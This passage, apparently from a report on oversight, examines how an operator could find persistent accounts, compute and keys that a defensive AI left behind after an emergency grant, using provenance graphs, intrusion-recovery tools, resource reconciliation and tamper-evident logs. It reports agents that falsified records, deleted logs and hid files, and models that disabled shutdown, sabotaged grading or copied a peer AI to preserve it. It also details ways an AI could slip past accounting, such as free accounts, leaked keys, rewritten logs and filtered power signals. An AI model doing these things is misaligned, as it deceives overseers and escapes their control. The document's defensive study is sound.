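The operator needs both methods, and comparing them is also useful. If tagging was compulsory from hour 0, an untagged account from those three days deserves attention first, because it came through a route the operator had not covered.

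### PROV and the work on agent provenance

Tags from different systems are easier to combine if they describe events in the same terms. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for describing how something came about. Its three core classes, as *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains, are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for an activity). Named relations connect them. For the operator's account, "wasGeneratedBy" would link the account to a patching job, and "wasAssociatedWith" would link the job to subagent 7. "actedOnBehalfOf" would link subagent 7 to the defensive AI, and the AI to the manager who gave it the grant.

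*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that "actedOnBehalfOf" corresponds exactly to the chain of delegation, so anyone can reconstruct the chain by following these links. The theorem in *ResidualAuth* suggests storing the individual links as well as the completed chain, because the chain alone would hide a second approval. The links show who was responsible for whom but not whether the underlying authority is still valid, so the parent grant needs its own entry.

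PROV needs some additions before it suits AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* notes that earlier extensions for software agents predate today's agent workflows and lack their central concepts. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the relations "use", "generate" and "derive" carry over unchanged, but others, including "depend on" and "invalidate", exist in PROV only in a weaker form than agents require. These two matter most for footholds, because the end of a grant should invalidate whatever depends on it alone. The survey also adds "support" and "contradict", but these concern evidence for a claim, not authorisation.

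*NovaFabric* (2026) describes PROV, a standard vocabulary, as a conceptual model with no means of querying what an agent did. The paper's own system keeps records that reveal tampering, maps onto PROV, and adds queries for an event's "blast radius", meaning everything the event went on to affect. An overseer could use such a query to list what followed from one stolen password.

Most current work does not record full lineage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, counts provenance as covered in 153 of 435 cases, but finds that most of that coverage is static logging. A static log records that an agent created an account at 9:14. To delete things safely, an overseer also needs to know what the agent derived from what.

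The same survey notes that methods that delete everything derived from a given source generally assume the chain of derivation never loops back to its start, yet agents that delegate to one another can create harmless loops. If account A renews account B's credential and B renews A's, a rule that keeps any account supported by a live account would keep both forever. The rule in *ResidualAuth* avoids this by requiring a path from the root, which neither account has once the emergency grant is gone.

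The other obstacle is the size of the graph. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a single task with dozens of calls, several subagents and searches over thousands of documents. Searching the resulting graph before each action would slow the agent down. PCAS, one system in that survey, records what caused each step as it runs, which avoids guessing later but still produces a large graph. The survey suggests keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. This would suit an emergency grant, since creating an account or a key is rare compared with reading a log. Reading a stored password would also have to count as high-risk, because copying it may be all the AI needs to do to keep access.

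### Tracing causes backwards

Where tags are missing, investigators can borrow from two decades of work on ordinary intrusions. In *Backtracking Intrusions* (2005), King and Chen built BackTracker, a tool that starts with something suspicious and finds what could have caused it. They noted that a disk image may show a machine's final state but lacks its complete history. *ResidualAuth* finds the same weakness in lists of permissions.

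While the machine runs, BackTracker logs each event in which one object affects another, such as a program starting a second program or reading or writing a file. After an intrusion, an administrator gives it a suspicious object and a time by which something was wrong with it. The tool starts a graph with that object and reads the log backwards. Whenever it finds an event that could have affected an object already in the graph, it adds the cause and the time of the event. It leaves out anything that happened to the cause after that time, because it could not have influenced the event.

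Suppose an unexplained account appears on the operator's network at 13:50. The log shows that an installation script created it and that the script had read a settings file at 13:40. A subagent had changed that file at 13:20, and an engineer changed it again at 13:45. The graph would include the script, the file and the subagent, but not the engineer's change, which came too late to influence the script.

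King and Chen tested the tool on deliberately vulnerable machines that attracted real attackers. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filtering brought it down to 24 objects and 28 events, which a person can read in a few minutes. In the busiest test, the logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day.

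The filtering was necessary because some files connect almost everything. On a Linux machine, the login program reads and writes a shared file of current sessions, so each new login appears to depend on every earlier one. One of the researchers had logged in several times that day to look for intruders, and shared files linked those sessions to the attacker's. The problem would be greater after an emergency, since the operator's engineers would have worked beside the AI for three days. King and Chen warn that ignoring a shared file can remove a vital link, and they recommend doing so only where it removes a lot of noise at little risk.

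### Undoing one party's changes

After finding the cause of an attack, an administrator still has to repair the damage. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) extends the method to run forwards as well. Once an administrator has confirmed the source of an attack, Taser marks everything the source could have affected as tainted. A program becomes tainted if a tainted program started it or if it read a tainted file, and a file becomes tainted if a tainted program wrote to it.

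Taser then undoes the tainted changes and leaves untainted files alone. To repair a tainted file's contents, it restores an older copy from a snapshot and repeats the legitimate changes made before the first tainted one. Later legitimate changes can conflict with the repair, and a person may have to resolve the conflicts.

The conflicts resemble the operator's problem with accounts the control room has begun to use. In one test, an administrator installed a media player in the wrong place, and the installer created a folder for browser plugins. The user later saved a PDF reader in that folder. Under the strictest policy tested, Taser deleted the reader with the rest. Under two looser policies, it renamed the folder to mark it as suspect, and the user had to retrieve the reader by hand.

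A test with a password file shows how hard it is to set the rules. The attacker added an administrator account by writing to the file where the machine stores its users. Every later login reads that file, so Taser's two stricter policies marked all later logins as tainted and would have undone everything those users did. When the researchers told Taser to ignore the password file, a repair one day after the attack undid at most two legitimate operations. But the attacker came back through the new account two days after the attack, and a repair run after a week missed that visit under two of the three policies.

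Even so, selective repair did far better than restoring the whole machine. Restoring a snapshot from just before that attack would have undone 633 legitimate operations after one day and 4,154 after a week.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that avoids much of the false taint. Retro removes the attacker's action and then repeats only the later actions whose inputs have changed. If a repeated action gives the same result as before, Retro goes no further along that path. Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself, and Alice logs in later. Alice's login reads the file that Eve changed, so Taser might undo Alice's session. Retro deletes Eve's line, looks up Alice's entry again, gets the same result and leaves her session alone.

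Retro recovered from all ten test attacks, including the six from the Taser paper, without undoing legitimate work or missing any of the attackers' changes. Six of the repairs needed no human help. Two required an administrator to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two required people to repeat some steps by hand. For an attack that changed a password, comparing results cut the number of programs to repair from 430 to 1.

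This precision takes considerable processing time and storage. On a single processor core, Retro's logging added between 35% and 127% to running times, and it filled between 4 and 150 gigabytes a day. A spare core removed most of the slowdown for a realistic website. Repeating an action can also cause unwanted changes. Once Eve's account was gone, the command that had created Alice's account would have given Alice a different user number, so the researchers had to treat that command as a special case.

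### When nearly everything looks tainted

Investigators often call this spread of taint "dependency explosion". It happens because dependence passes from one object to the next, and every busy computer has a few objects that almost everything uses, such as shared files and long-running programs. Goel and colleagues normally let a web server's taint end when the server switched to a different visitor. When they let the taint last for the life of the server process, the number of legitimate operations that two of their policies would have undone a day later rose from 11 to 415.

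An emergency grant is close to the worst case. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a later paper from the Taser project, says that Taser works well when an attack takes place in one session and leaves few traces, but that linking several sessions is hard. The grid operator's AI and its subagents worked across a whole network for three days. The nearest equivalent in Retro's tests is an attack that replaced the program for remote logins. Retro had 530 programs to repair in that test whether or not it compared results, because every later login really had gone through the attacker's program.

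The assumptions behind these tools also may not hold after an emergency grant. All three rely on the core of the operating system being intact, and an AI with permission to install software anywhere might have altered it, even for good reasons. Retro repairs a single machine and cannot repeat a conversation with an outside server. It also relies on administrators noticing a wide-ranging intrusion promptly and before the system deletes its old logs. The last condition is the easiest to meet, because the overseers can keep every log from the first hour of the grant.

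An AI agent may read hundreds of documents before it acts, and any of them could have influenced the action, a problem the older tools never had to handle. That influence has no obvious endpoint, unlike a web server's work for one visitor, which ends before the next visitor's request begins. Overseers could create endpoints by having the AI start a new subagent for each task and give it only the material the task requires. This would make the AI less flexible in a crisis but keep the later lineage graph much smaller.

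The operator should also limit what the tracing tools search for. Taint marks whatever the AI could have influenced, and after three days of emergency powers that includes most of the network. Removing all of it would mean rebuilding the network completely. A foothold has to provide access, so the operator can concentrate on events that create or reveal access: new accounts, keys, processes, leases and connected machines, and any reading of stored secrets. BackTracker similarly logged mainly the events that give an attacker the most control.

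In the grid case, these events led to only 63 leftovers. Most should have a tag that leads back to the emergency grant, and the operator can send those straight to their owners. The operator can then trace the untagged or doubtful ones backwards, one at a time, which produces a much smaller graph than following everything the AI did forwards from hour 0.

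## Resource accounting: finding what the inventory has missed

Investigators can trace an account backwards only after someone has found it. Lineage covers only what the operator's systems recorded, so its entries can all be accurate and still miss an account. Resource accounting checks for such gaps by comparing the total compute, money, storage and network traffic used with the amounts used by known activities. Any unexplained use suggests an activity missing from the inventory.

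Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declarations are correct and, separately, whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this practice to examine how states could check each other's large AI projects. Checking the entries in an inventory cannot show that it is complete, because a missing account has no entry to check.

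In August 1986, a small accounting error exposed an intruder at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) attributes the error to an account that somebody had added without a billing address, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* puts the discrepancy at 75 cents. Staff removed the account but soon noticed somebody with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, where even an intruder with full control of the computer could not see them. The grid operator likewise needs totals that its AI could not have altered.

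### Reconciliation, step by step

Accountants call this kind of matching reconciliation. For the grid operator it would go as follows:

1. Set the period and the boundary. The period starts at hour 0 and continues past hour 72, until the operator has dealt with every foothold. The boundary takes in every account the operator pays for or controls.
2. Get the totals directly from the cloud companies, the bank and anyone else who keeps them. A copy that passed through a machine the AI administered is not good enough.
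3. List the known activities, with evidence of how much each one used.
4. Subtract the known use from the total, hour by hour where the records allow it.
5. Investigate the remainder until somebody can say what caused it.

Several totals are worth collecting, because each covers something the others miss:

| Total | Who keeps it | What a remainder could be | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Cloud companies | A rented machine that nobody listed | They cover only accounts the operator pays for |
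| Identity directory, the list of accounts a network accepts | The operator, or a company that hosts it | An account with no tag or owner | An AI with administrator powers could edit it |
| Public certificate logs, which list the certificates issued to websites | Independent log operators | A website that nobody remembers setting up | Credentials made with the operator's own signing key do not appear |
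| Network meters | The internet provider | A large transfer, perhaps of a copied model | They rarely show what the traffic contained |
| Bank records | The bank | An unknown supplier | Free services leave no payment |

The identity directory needs the most care, because the AI administered the directory's network. The operator could solve this before the crisis by sending a record of each directory change, as it happens, to a store the AI can't reach.

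### The missing 576 GPU-hours

A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and cloud companies charge for it by the hour. Suppose the operator was billed for 10,000 GPU-hours across its three rented clusters during the 72-hour grant. Sixty GPUs filtered traffic to the control network for all 72 hours (4,320 GPU-hours), another 50 analysed logs for all 72 hours (3,600), and 47 tested patches for 32 hours (1,504). Those activities add up to 9,424 GPU-hours, leaving 576 unaccounted for.

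The 576 GPU-hours are exactly what eight GPUs would use in 72 hours. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, so the AI may have started one extra server in the first hour. But 24 GPUs running for a day would use the same amount, and so would 576 GPUs running for an hour. The provider's hourly records would show which it was. They should also identify the machine and the credential that started it, which investigators could then trace back.

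The remainder is less than 6% of the bill, so the operator needs accurate measurements of the known activities. If its figure for them could be wrong by 10%, the error could reach 942 GPU-hours, and the unexplained 576 might be only idle machines and rounding. Reconciliation is much easier after the grant ends, because there is less legitimate use to subtract. If the operator has approved only the traffic filter, the bill for hour 80 should show 60 GPUs, and a figure of 68 would be easy to notice.

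A remainder of zero would not settle the matter either. Perhaps the traffic filter needed only 52 of its 60 GPUs. The AI could have used the other eight for something else, and the bill would still balance. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to test for this, which is to work out how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken:

chip-hours = operations in the job ÷ (the chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum achieved)

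A chip that can do at most 10^15 operations a second can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At 40% of that maximum, a job of 10^21 operations should take about 694 GPU-hours. If the AI reports 1,000, somebody has to explain the other 306.

The weak point is the share achieved, which Baker and colleagues report can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They advise assuming efficient use, so that nobody can hide work behind a claim of inefficiency, but they acknowledge that honest users may then fail the test. A traffic filter set up in the middle of an attack is unlikely to be efficient. Counting operations can also mislead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations that took 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The operator would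 do better to run the filter on a test machine and see how many GPUs it needs.

Baker and colleagues designed their method for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A state checking a treaty could ignore eight GPUs, but the grid operator can't, since eight may be enough to run a capable model.

When a finding remains ambiguous, they propose that the checker escalate in steps. It first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious area more closely, and then asks for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it can demand that the computers be switched off while the investigation continues. The grid operator could follow the same order, but one of its clusters runs the filter that protects the control network. Engineers would have to move that filter to a machine they trust before switching the cluster off.

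### Estimating how many accounts nobody has seen

Cloud companies meter GPUs, but nobody meters service accounts, so the operator has no total from which to subtract the accounts it has found. It can estimate the total by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method, called capture and recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large body of software.

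Suppose the operator's administrators search the directory and find 36 service accounts from the emergency. Separately, analysts watching network logins find 30, of which 27 are also on the administrators' list. The administrators therefore found 90% of the analysts' accounts. If they also found 90% of all the accounts, the total is 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40. Together the lists contain 36 + 30 − 27 = 39 different accounts, so one is probably still missing.

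The expected number of unseen accounts is one, but the actual number could differ. With lists this good and 40 accounts in all, chance would leave none unseen about a third of the time and three or more about 8% of the time.

More seriously, the method assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that an account missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Suppose the AI also opened ten accounts on a supplier's system that neither search covers. The lists would still contain 36 and 30 names, with 27 in common, so the formula would still give 40, although the true total would be 50.

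The estimate is also too low if some accounts are merely harder to find. Suppose each search finds 90% of 20 ordinary accounts and 30% of 20 well-hidden ones. On average, each list would have 24 accounts, and 18 would be on both. The estimate would be 24 × 24 / 18 = 32, eight fewer than the actual 40. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) deals with estimates from several lists and warns that irreparably dependent lists hold no information about whatever is missing from all of them. An AI trying to hide an account would produce that kind of dependence, because an administrator who can remove an account from the directory can often remove its logins from the logs.

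Overestimates are easier to correct. If two of the 27 accounts found by both searches are listed under different names and nobody notices, the estimate rises to 43. If one search covers the office network and the other mainly covers the cloud, few accounts will be on both lists and the estimate will be far too high.

The method is therefore better for detecting an incomplete search than for confirming a complete one. If lists of 36 and 30 accounts had only 15 in common, the estimate would be 72 accounts against 51 seen, leaving an estimated 21 to find. An estimate of 40 against 39 seen is encouraging only if the two lists come from sources that the AI could not have altered in the same way.

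### Blind spots

Some footholds do not appear in any total the operator can see, such as the small free accounts that many cloud companies and code-hosting sites offer. A free account is too small to run a large model, but it can store a signing key or run a short program that reconnects to the operator's network every night.

Use of a borrowed credential is harder to detect because the charges go to someone else. Stoll's team traced part of the intruder's route to the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia. The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States and showed that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed them. The laboratory could not have found those calls in its own books. After the contractor tightened access to its modems, the intruder came in by other routes, including a German university where he had switched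 off the accounting. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents also stored files in a stranger's account, which would have cost OpenAI nothing.

Stoll also observed that the intruder seemed to prefer taking over unused accounts to creating new ones. Counting accounts does not reveal this, because the total stays the same. The operator also has to compare activity and look for accounts that were unused for months before the emergency and then became active.

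The two copies of the AI at partner utilities run on the partners' machines and electricity, so the partners would have to do their own reconciliation. Baker and colleagues similarly say that accounting can show that no large undeclared work took place in known data centres, but that finding hidden ones takes other methods, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection. The operator could ask its own employees and suppliers what they did for the AI during the emergency, since someone who set up an account after a hurried phone call may remember it even if no record exists.

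Finally, a foothold can be too small for a power meter to detect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) examines whether an inspector could tell from a facility's power use that it had replaced its declared work with a training run. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one of the paper's illustrations, and ordinary use of a model does not. However, a filter that removes a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm also removes the signal, and leaves the other frequencies unchanged. The paper is about an entire facility changing its work, but a foothold could be as small as eight GPUs. At 700 watts each, they would draw 5.6 kilowatts, which is less than 0.1% of the power of a 10-megawatt data centre, so a meter for the whole site would not reveal them.

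### What organisations lose track of in normal times

Reconciliation works best if the records matched the resources in use before the crisis, which is often not the case for machine accounts. An organisation usually opens an employee's account when they are hired and closes it when they leave, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that accounts for programs are created outside that process and never reviewed.

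Most published figures on machine accounts come from companies that sell tools for managing them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) collects several. Entro Labs, the research arm of one such company, counted 144 machine identities for each human one in the first half of 2025, while a market-research report gives a conservative figure of 17 to 1. The two sources probably count different things. Veza, which sells software for managing access, reports that the share of permissions it classes as ungoverned rose from 5% to 28% between 2024 and 2025. Machine accounts greatly outnumber people in both ratios, but an operator can't use any of these figures to determine how many of its own machine accounts it has lost track of.

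Even if only 5% of the operator's 1,000 pre-emergency machine accounts had no known owner, 50 unexplained accounts would be mixed in with the AI's 40. Permissions would not help much in telling them apart. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, followed the machine accounts in one large organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud. Of the accounts that appeared after the study began, 98.8% had exactly the same permissions, when first seen, as an account already there. This result comes from a single organisation, but it suggests that a dated list of accounts from just before hour 0 would identify the new ones better than any study of their permissions.

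When an organisation gives up a rented cloud server, it may also forget to delete the domain name record that directs visitors from a web address to that server. Somebody else can then rent the released resource and receive the visitors. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) cites an earlier study that found more than 700,000 of these abandoned records, and presents the first evidence of attackers using them. If the grid operator cancelled a rented cluster during its clean-up but left the cluster's domain name record in place, a copy of the AI could rent the resource and receive whatever the operator's machines still sent to that address.

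The best academic evidence concerns leaked keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys that let programs use outside services, then tested them with harmless requests to 14 providers. They found 1,748 that worked. These keys had been public for 12 months on average, and the longest for 60 months, as far back as the researchers looked. One exposed key belonged to a national energy provider and was in the code of a page on an administrative portal.

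The researchers then wrote to the owners. Within two weeks the number of exposed keys had fallen by half, but the number of tracked keys that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. One key can also do a lot of damage. Demir and colleagues found a single credential that opened 3,496 code repositories.

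The main figure for longer periods comes from GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets and so benefits from alarming numbers. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) says that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the company's count of leaks as a vendor measurement and not a census, because the result depends on what the detector looks for and how it treats duplicates. Still, the slow response that Demir and colleagues measured makes the 64% believable. GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear of causing an outage by replacing a key that something still uses. The control room would have the same worry about its 40 accounts.

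An AI with internet access during an emergency could find many working keys that belong to other people. The operator's own accounting would not show the AI's use of them.

### Customer checks and usage reports

Cloud companies can see some of what the operator cannot. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks on large customers, like those banks carry out. A provider can tell from the order how much compute a customer wants, without looking at the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends that providers also keep essential usage records, which could connect compute to real people and companies and help investigators after an incident. The coverage could be wide, because according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI development takes place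 on rented chips, and a few companies own most of the large data centres outside China.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an audit of these records. The provider would calculate each customer's total operations by multiplying the chips' top speed by their utilisation, the time in use and the number of chips. It would check that total against the hours it billed and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers above some threshold. A customer could also avoid detection by dividing its work among several providers, so they recommend that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

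Such reports would do little for the grid operator. A threshold meant to catch large AI projects would be far above 576 GPU-hours, and a report every six months would come too late. These reports also judge risk by the amount of compute used, and a copied signing key uses almost none. The underlying records are more promising, because a provider that knows who is behind each account could tell the operator on the first morning which accounts somebody had opened in the operator's name since hour 0. An identity check might also stop the AI from opening an account under an invented name, or at least force it to involve a person who would remember it.

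It is uncertain whether providers will hold such records. Avellar and Grunewald note that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although a bill in Congress would allow the government to do so.

The main objection is privacy. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* expects the industry to strongly resist any rule that weakens this protection. The paper also concedes that providers often can't verify what customers say they are using the compute for.

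This objection has little force for the operator's own accounts, because the operator is the customer and can agree in advance to full disclosure. It is much stronger for accounts in somebody else's name. Letting a power company search the records of all a provider's customers for signs of its AI would expose many people who have nothing to do with the AI. Stoll's team needed a court order to trace the intruder's calls through the telephone network, and a similar safeguard seems right here. The provider could search for specific details, such as a payment card or network address the AI is known to have used, and disclose only the matches.

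### Budgets and quotas

Resource accounting is easier if the operator decides before the crisis how the AI will pay for things. A budget limits how much money it can spend, and a quota limits quantities such as the number of GPUs it can run at once. If the AI has to buy everything through one cloud account and one payment card used for nothing else, the totals contain only emergency spending and there is much less to subtract.

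Separate quotas for each task help further. In the grid case, the traffic filter would have 60 GPUs, the log analysis 50 and the patch testing 47. The provider's system would not start another eight GPUs until somebody approved a new task, and that approval would leave a record. The limits have to be in the provider's settings, and only a person should be able to raise them, because an AI with administrator powers could change a limit set on the operator's network.

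The card should stop working at hour 72. That will not stop a machine the AI has already paid for, so the operator also needs to reclaim unused credit and cancel reservations.

Limits that are too low can cause harm, since the AI could run out of compute in the middle of an attack. A manager who can release a reserve at any hour would reduce that risk. A tight budget also gives the AI a reason to use free services and other people's keys, which would not appear in the operator's accounts. A generous budget with strict rules about where the AI can spend it is probably safer.

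## Whether the AI's own records and reports can be trusted

An unexplained 576 GPU-hours would alert the grid operator to a gap in its inventory, and the AI that used them could probably say at once what they were for. It knows more about the footholds than anyone else, because it made them. The operator has three sources to draw on:

- logs the AI writes, such as a running diary of its work;
- logs written by systems the AI cannot alter, such as a cloud company's record of who started a machine;
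- the AI's answers when somebody asks it to list what it created.

Suppose the AI created a backup account in hour 9. Its diary gives the reason, the cloud company's log gives the time and the credential, and at hour 72 the AI includes the account in its list. The match between the diary and the list adds little evidence, because the AI wrote both and may have consulted the diary to write the list. The cloud company's log is better evidence that the account exists because it comes from outside the AI.

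The AI had administrator rights across the network, so the operator should sort the logs by who could have altered them during those 72 hours, regardless of who normally writes them.

### Falsified and missing records in July

The METR and Redwood Research investigators worked mainly from transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the agents behind the July break-in falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents said they wanted to deceive an automated scorer and did not mention human investigators. More careful falsification would have been harder to notice, so the true number may be higher.

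Some agents also tried to edit or delete logs in their own workspaces, although others correctly concluded that the authoritative record was kept elsewhere. The investigators found no case of an agent changing that record after the fact, but could not rule it out. Oddly, the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which appeared in the same transcripts. Overseers should keep records of an AI's reasoning for such investigations, though an AI that expected them to read it might be less candid.

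Wijk and colleagues also estimated how much their transcripts were missing. They picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because most transcripts were slightly incomplete, they put their actual coverage at a bit over 90%. The grid operator could do the same by taking 100 random logins from an outside log and counting how many match entries in the AI's diary.

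Hugging Face did not have the transcripts, and it reconstructed about 17,600 actions largely from the logs of the agents' outside sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier on Security, it retrieved only some of those logs, and the agents had administrator control of the sandbox. The agents could therefore have altered the logs, so the match with Hugging Face's own platform logs is especially valuable.

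Outsiders provided another check in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a group followed a trail of public links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. The group included the makers of a product the agents had tried to use. The agents had tried to delete evidence, but these links had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but said the code duplicated what it already had. If that is correct, it is an encouraging sign that Hugging Face's reconstruction was fairly complete.

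Other recovered records covered much less. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where agents had stored files. A monitoring team retrieved 510 of the 544 items, but the uploads spanned less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

### Using another AI to read the evidence

An investigation on this scale probably needs AI to read the records, which raises the question of whether that AI can be trusted too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million message-board entries, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could but had to rely heavily on the agents' judgement.

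The investigators describe these agents as "often-unreliable" and say that some errors went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. The model had also taken part in the break-in, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them. Even so, they say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

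Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, to decipher most of the attack code that the agents had encrypted. The grid operator should also avoid using its defensive AI, or a closely related model, to investigate that AI's conduct. The operator could give the same sample of records to two unrelated models and have people read the original records wherever the models disagree. People should also read some of the records on which the models agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

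### How tamper-evident logging works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually by using a hash, a short number that a standard formula calculates from data. The common SHA-256 formula always produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

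- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

Suppose the AI edits entry 2 to hide an account. Hash 2 changes, so hash 3 and every later hash no longer match. But if the AI controls the whole file, it can recalculate them all in moments. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to somebody outside the AI's reach at regular intervals. If the operator does this every hour, the AI can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The 72 hashes would total 2,304 bytes and fit on a sheet of paper.

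Append-only storage adds protection because it accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted until a set date. It prevents tampering that a hash chain would only reveal, as long as the AI cannot change the storage settings. The operator should therefore keep the log in an account for which the AI has no credentials.

The log also needs to come from a program outside the AI's control. For example, every command could pass through a gateway that logs it before forwarding it. If the AI writes the entries, the chain and the storage protect only what it chose to write.

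None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the AI gives a misleading purpose for an account, the log will preserve it unchanged, and a separate writer has no way to determine the real purpose.

Missing entries are harder to detect. Removing one from the middle breaks the hash chain, but removing the last ten leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An outside copy of the latest hash would expose that removal. The operator still has to compare the log with outside totals to find actions that bypassed the gateway and never produced an entry. The log writer can also add an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that an interruption in logging is obvious.

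### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can show where a record came from. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines work that passes between agents run by different companies. After an incident, investigators need to know which company released an output and whether the company that supposedly delegated the work had approved it.

The software that runs the agent calculates a hash of the output and signs it, together with the company's name and the time. The agent does not hold the signing key or fill in the signed fields. Anyone with the output can check that this company's system released exactly those bytes, as long as the software can be trusted and the key is still secret. The signature does not show that the output is true or safe, so if the defensive AI left three footholds off a list, the list would still carry a valid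 signature.

Liu and Yu compare three designs for recording delegation. In the simplest, each record contains the hash of its parent record, as in a hash chain, and only the company receiving the work signs the new record. Someone who steals a partner utility's key can therefore sign a record that names any of the grid operator's visible records as its parent, making it look as if the operator had delegated the work. A variant that arranges the hashes in a tree has the same weakness. In the third design, both companies must sign the link, so the forgery fails without the operator's signature. Each record also gives the length of the chain leading to it, which exposes missing records.

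Liu and Yu prove that, if the signatures and hashes are sound, a thief with only the partner's key has a negligible chance of forging such a link. In a small live test, the double signature raised the average time for a task from 771 to 813 milliseconds, or about 5.5%. The more serious drawback is that delegation stops if the delegating company's signing system does not respond, which could be dangerous during an attack on the network.

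This design would help the grid operator check whether its signing system had approved the two copies of its AI at partner utilities. If a copy had no link signed by the operator, nobody could claim that the system had approved it. A signed link would show that the system had approved the copy, but not that a manager had intended the approval.

The design helps much less with footholds inside the operator's own network. In all three designs, whoever has a company's key can rewrite that company's part of the history from any point onward. If both companies' keys leak, the double signature fails too. The operator therefore needs a key used only for evidence that the AI can't reach, separate from the signing key it made for the field crews. Someone must also control which keys count as genuine, or the AI could register a new company and sign as that company.

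### Experiments on disclosure and concealment

Logs may never show why the AI opened an account, so the operator will also want to ask the AI. In one set of tests, researchers gave agents a hidden objective and then interrogated them. Ordinary agents almost never revealed it. The researchers also trained a version to admit simple mistakes in its answers to 385 high-school-level factual questions. That version nearly always revealed its objective, even when it was told to keep it secret and given a false one to offer instead. An operator would have to do this training before the crisis. An AI hiding something for its own reasons may also behave differently from one that researchers told to hide it.

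Other experiments concern concealment that nobody requested. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI from shutdown. The model received an ordinary task and some information about its past dealings with the other AI. In one scenario, it had to grade 20 of the other AI's answers, and an honest grade would lead to the other AI's removal. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the instructions left out the file containing the other AI.

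All eight models protected the other AI in some way. They introduced errors, disabled shutdown settings or copied the other AI to a different server, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. They did so more often when the other AI had cooperated in the past. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models sometimes graded accurately when they thought people were watching and then altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

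*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they tested Gemini again. The replication found that models protected a human employee from dismissal about as readily as they protected an AI from shutdown, so the behaviour doesn't seem to come from a special loyalty among AIs.

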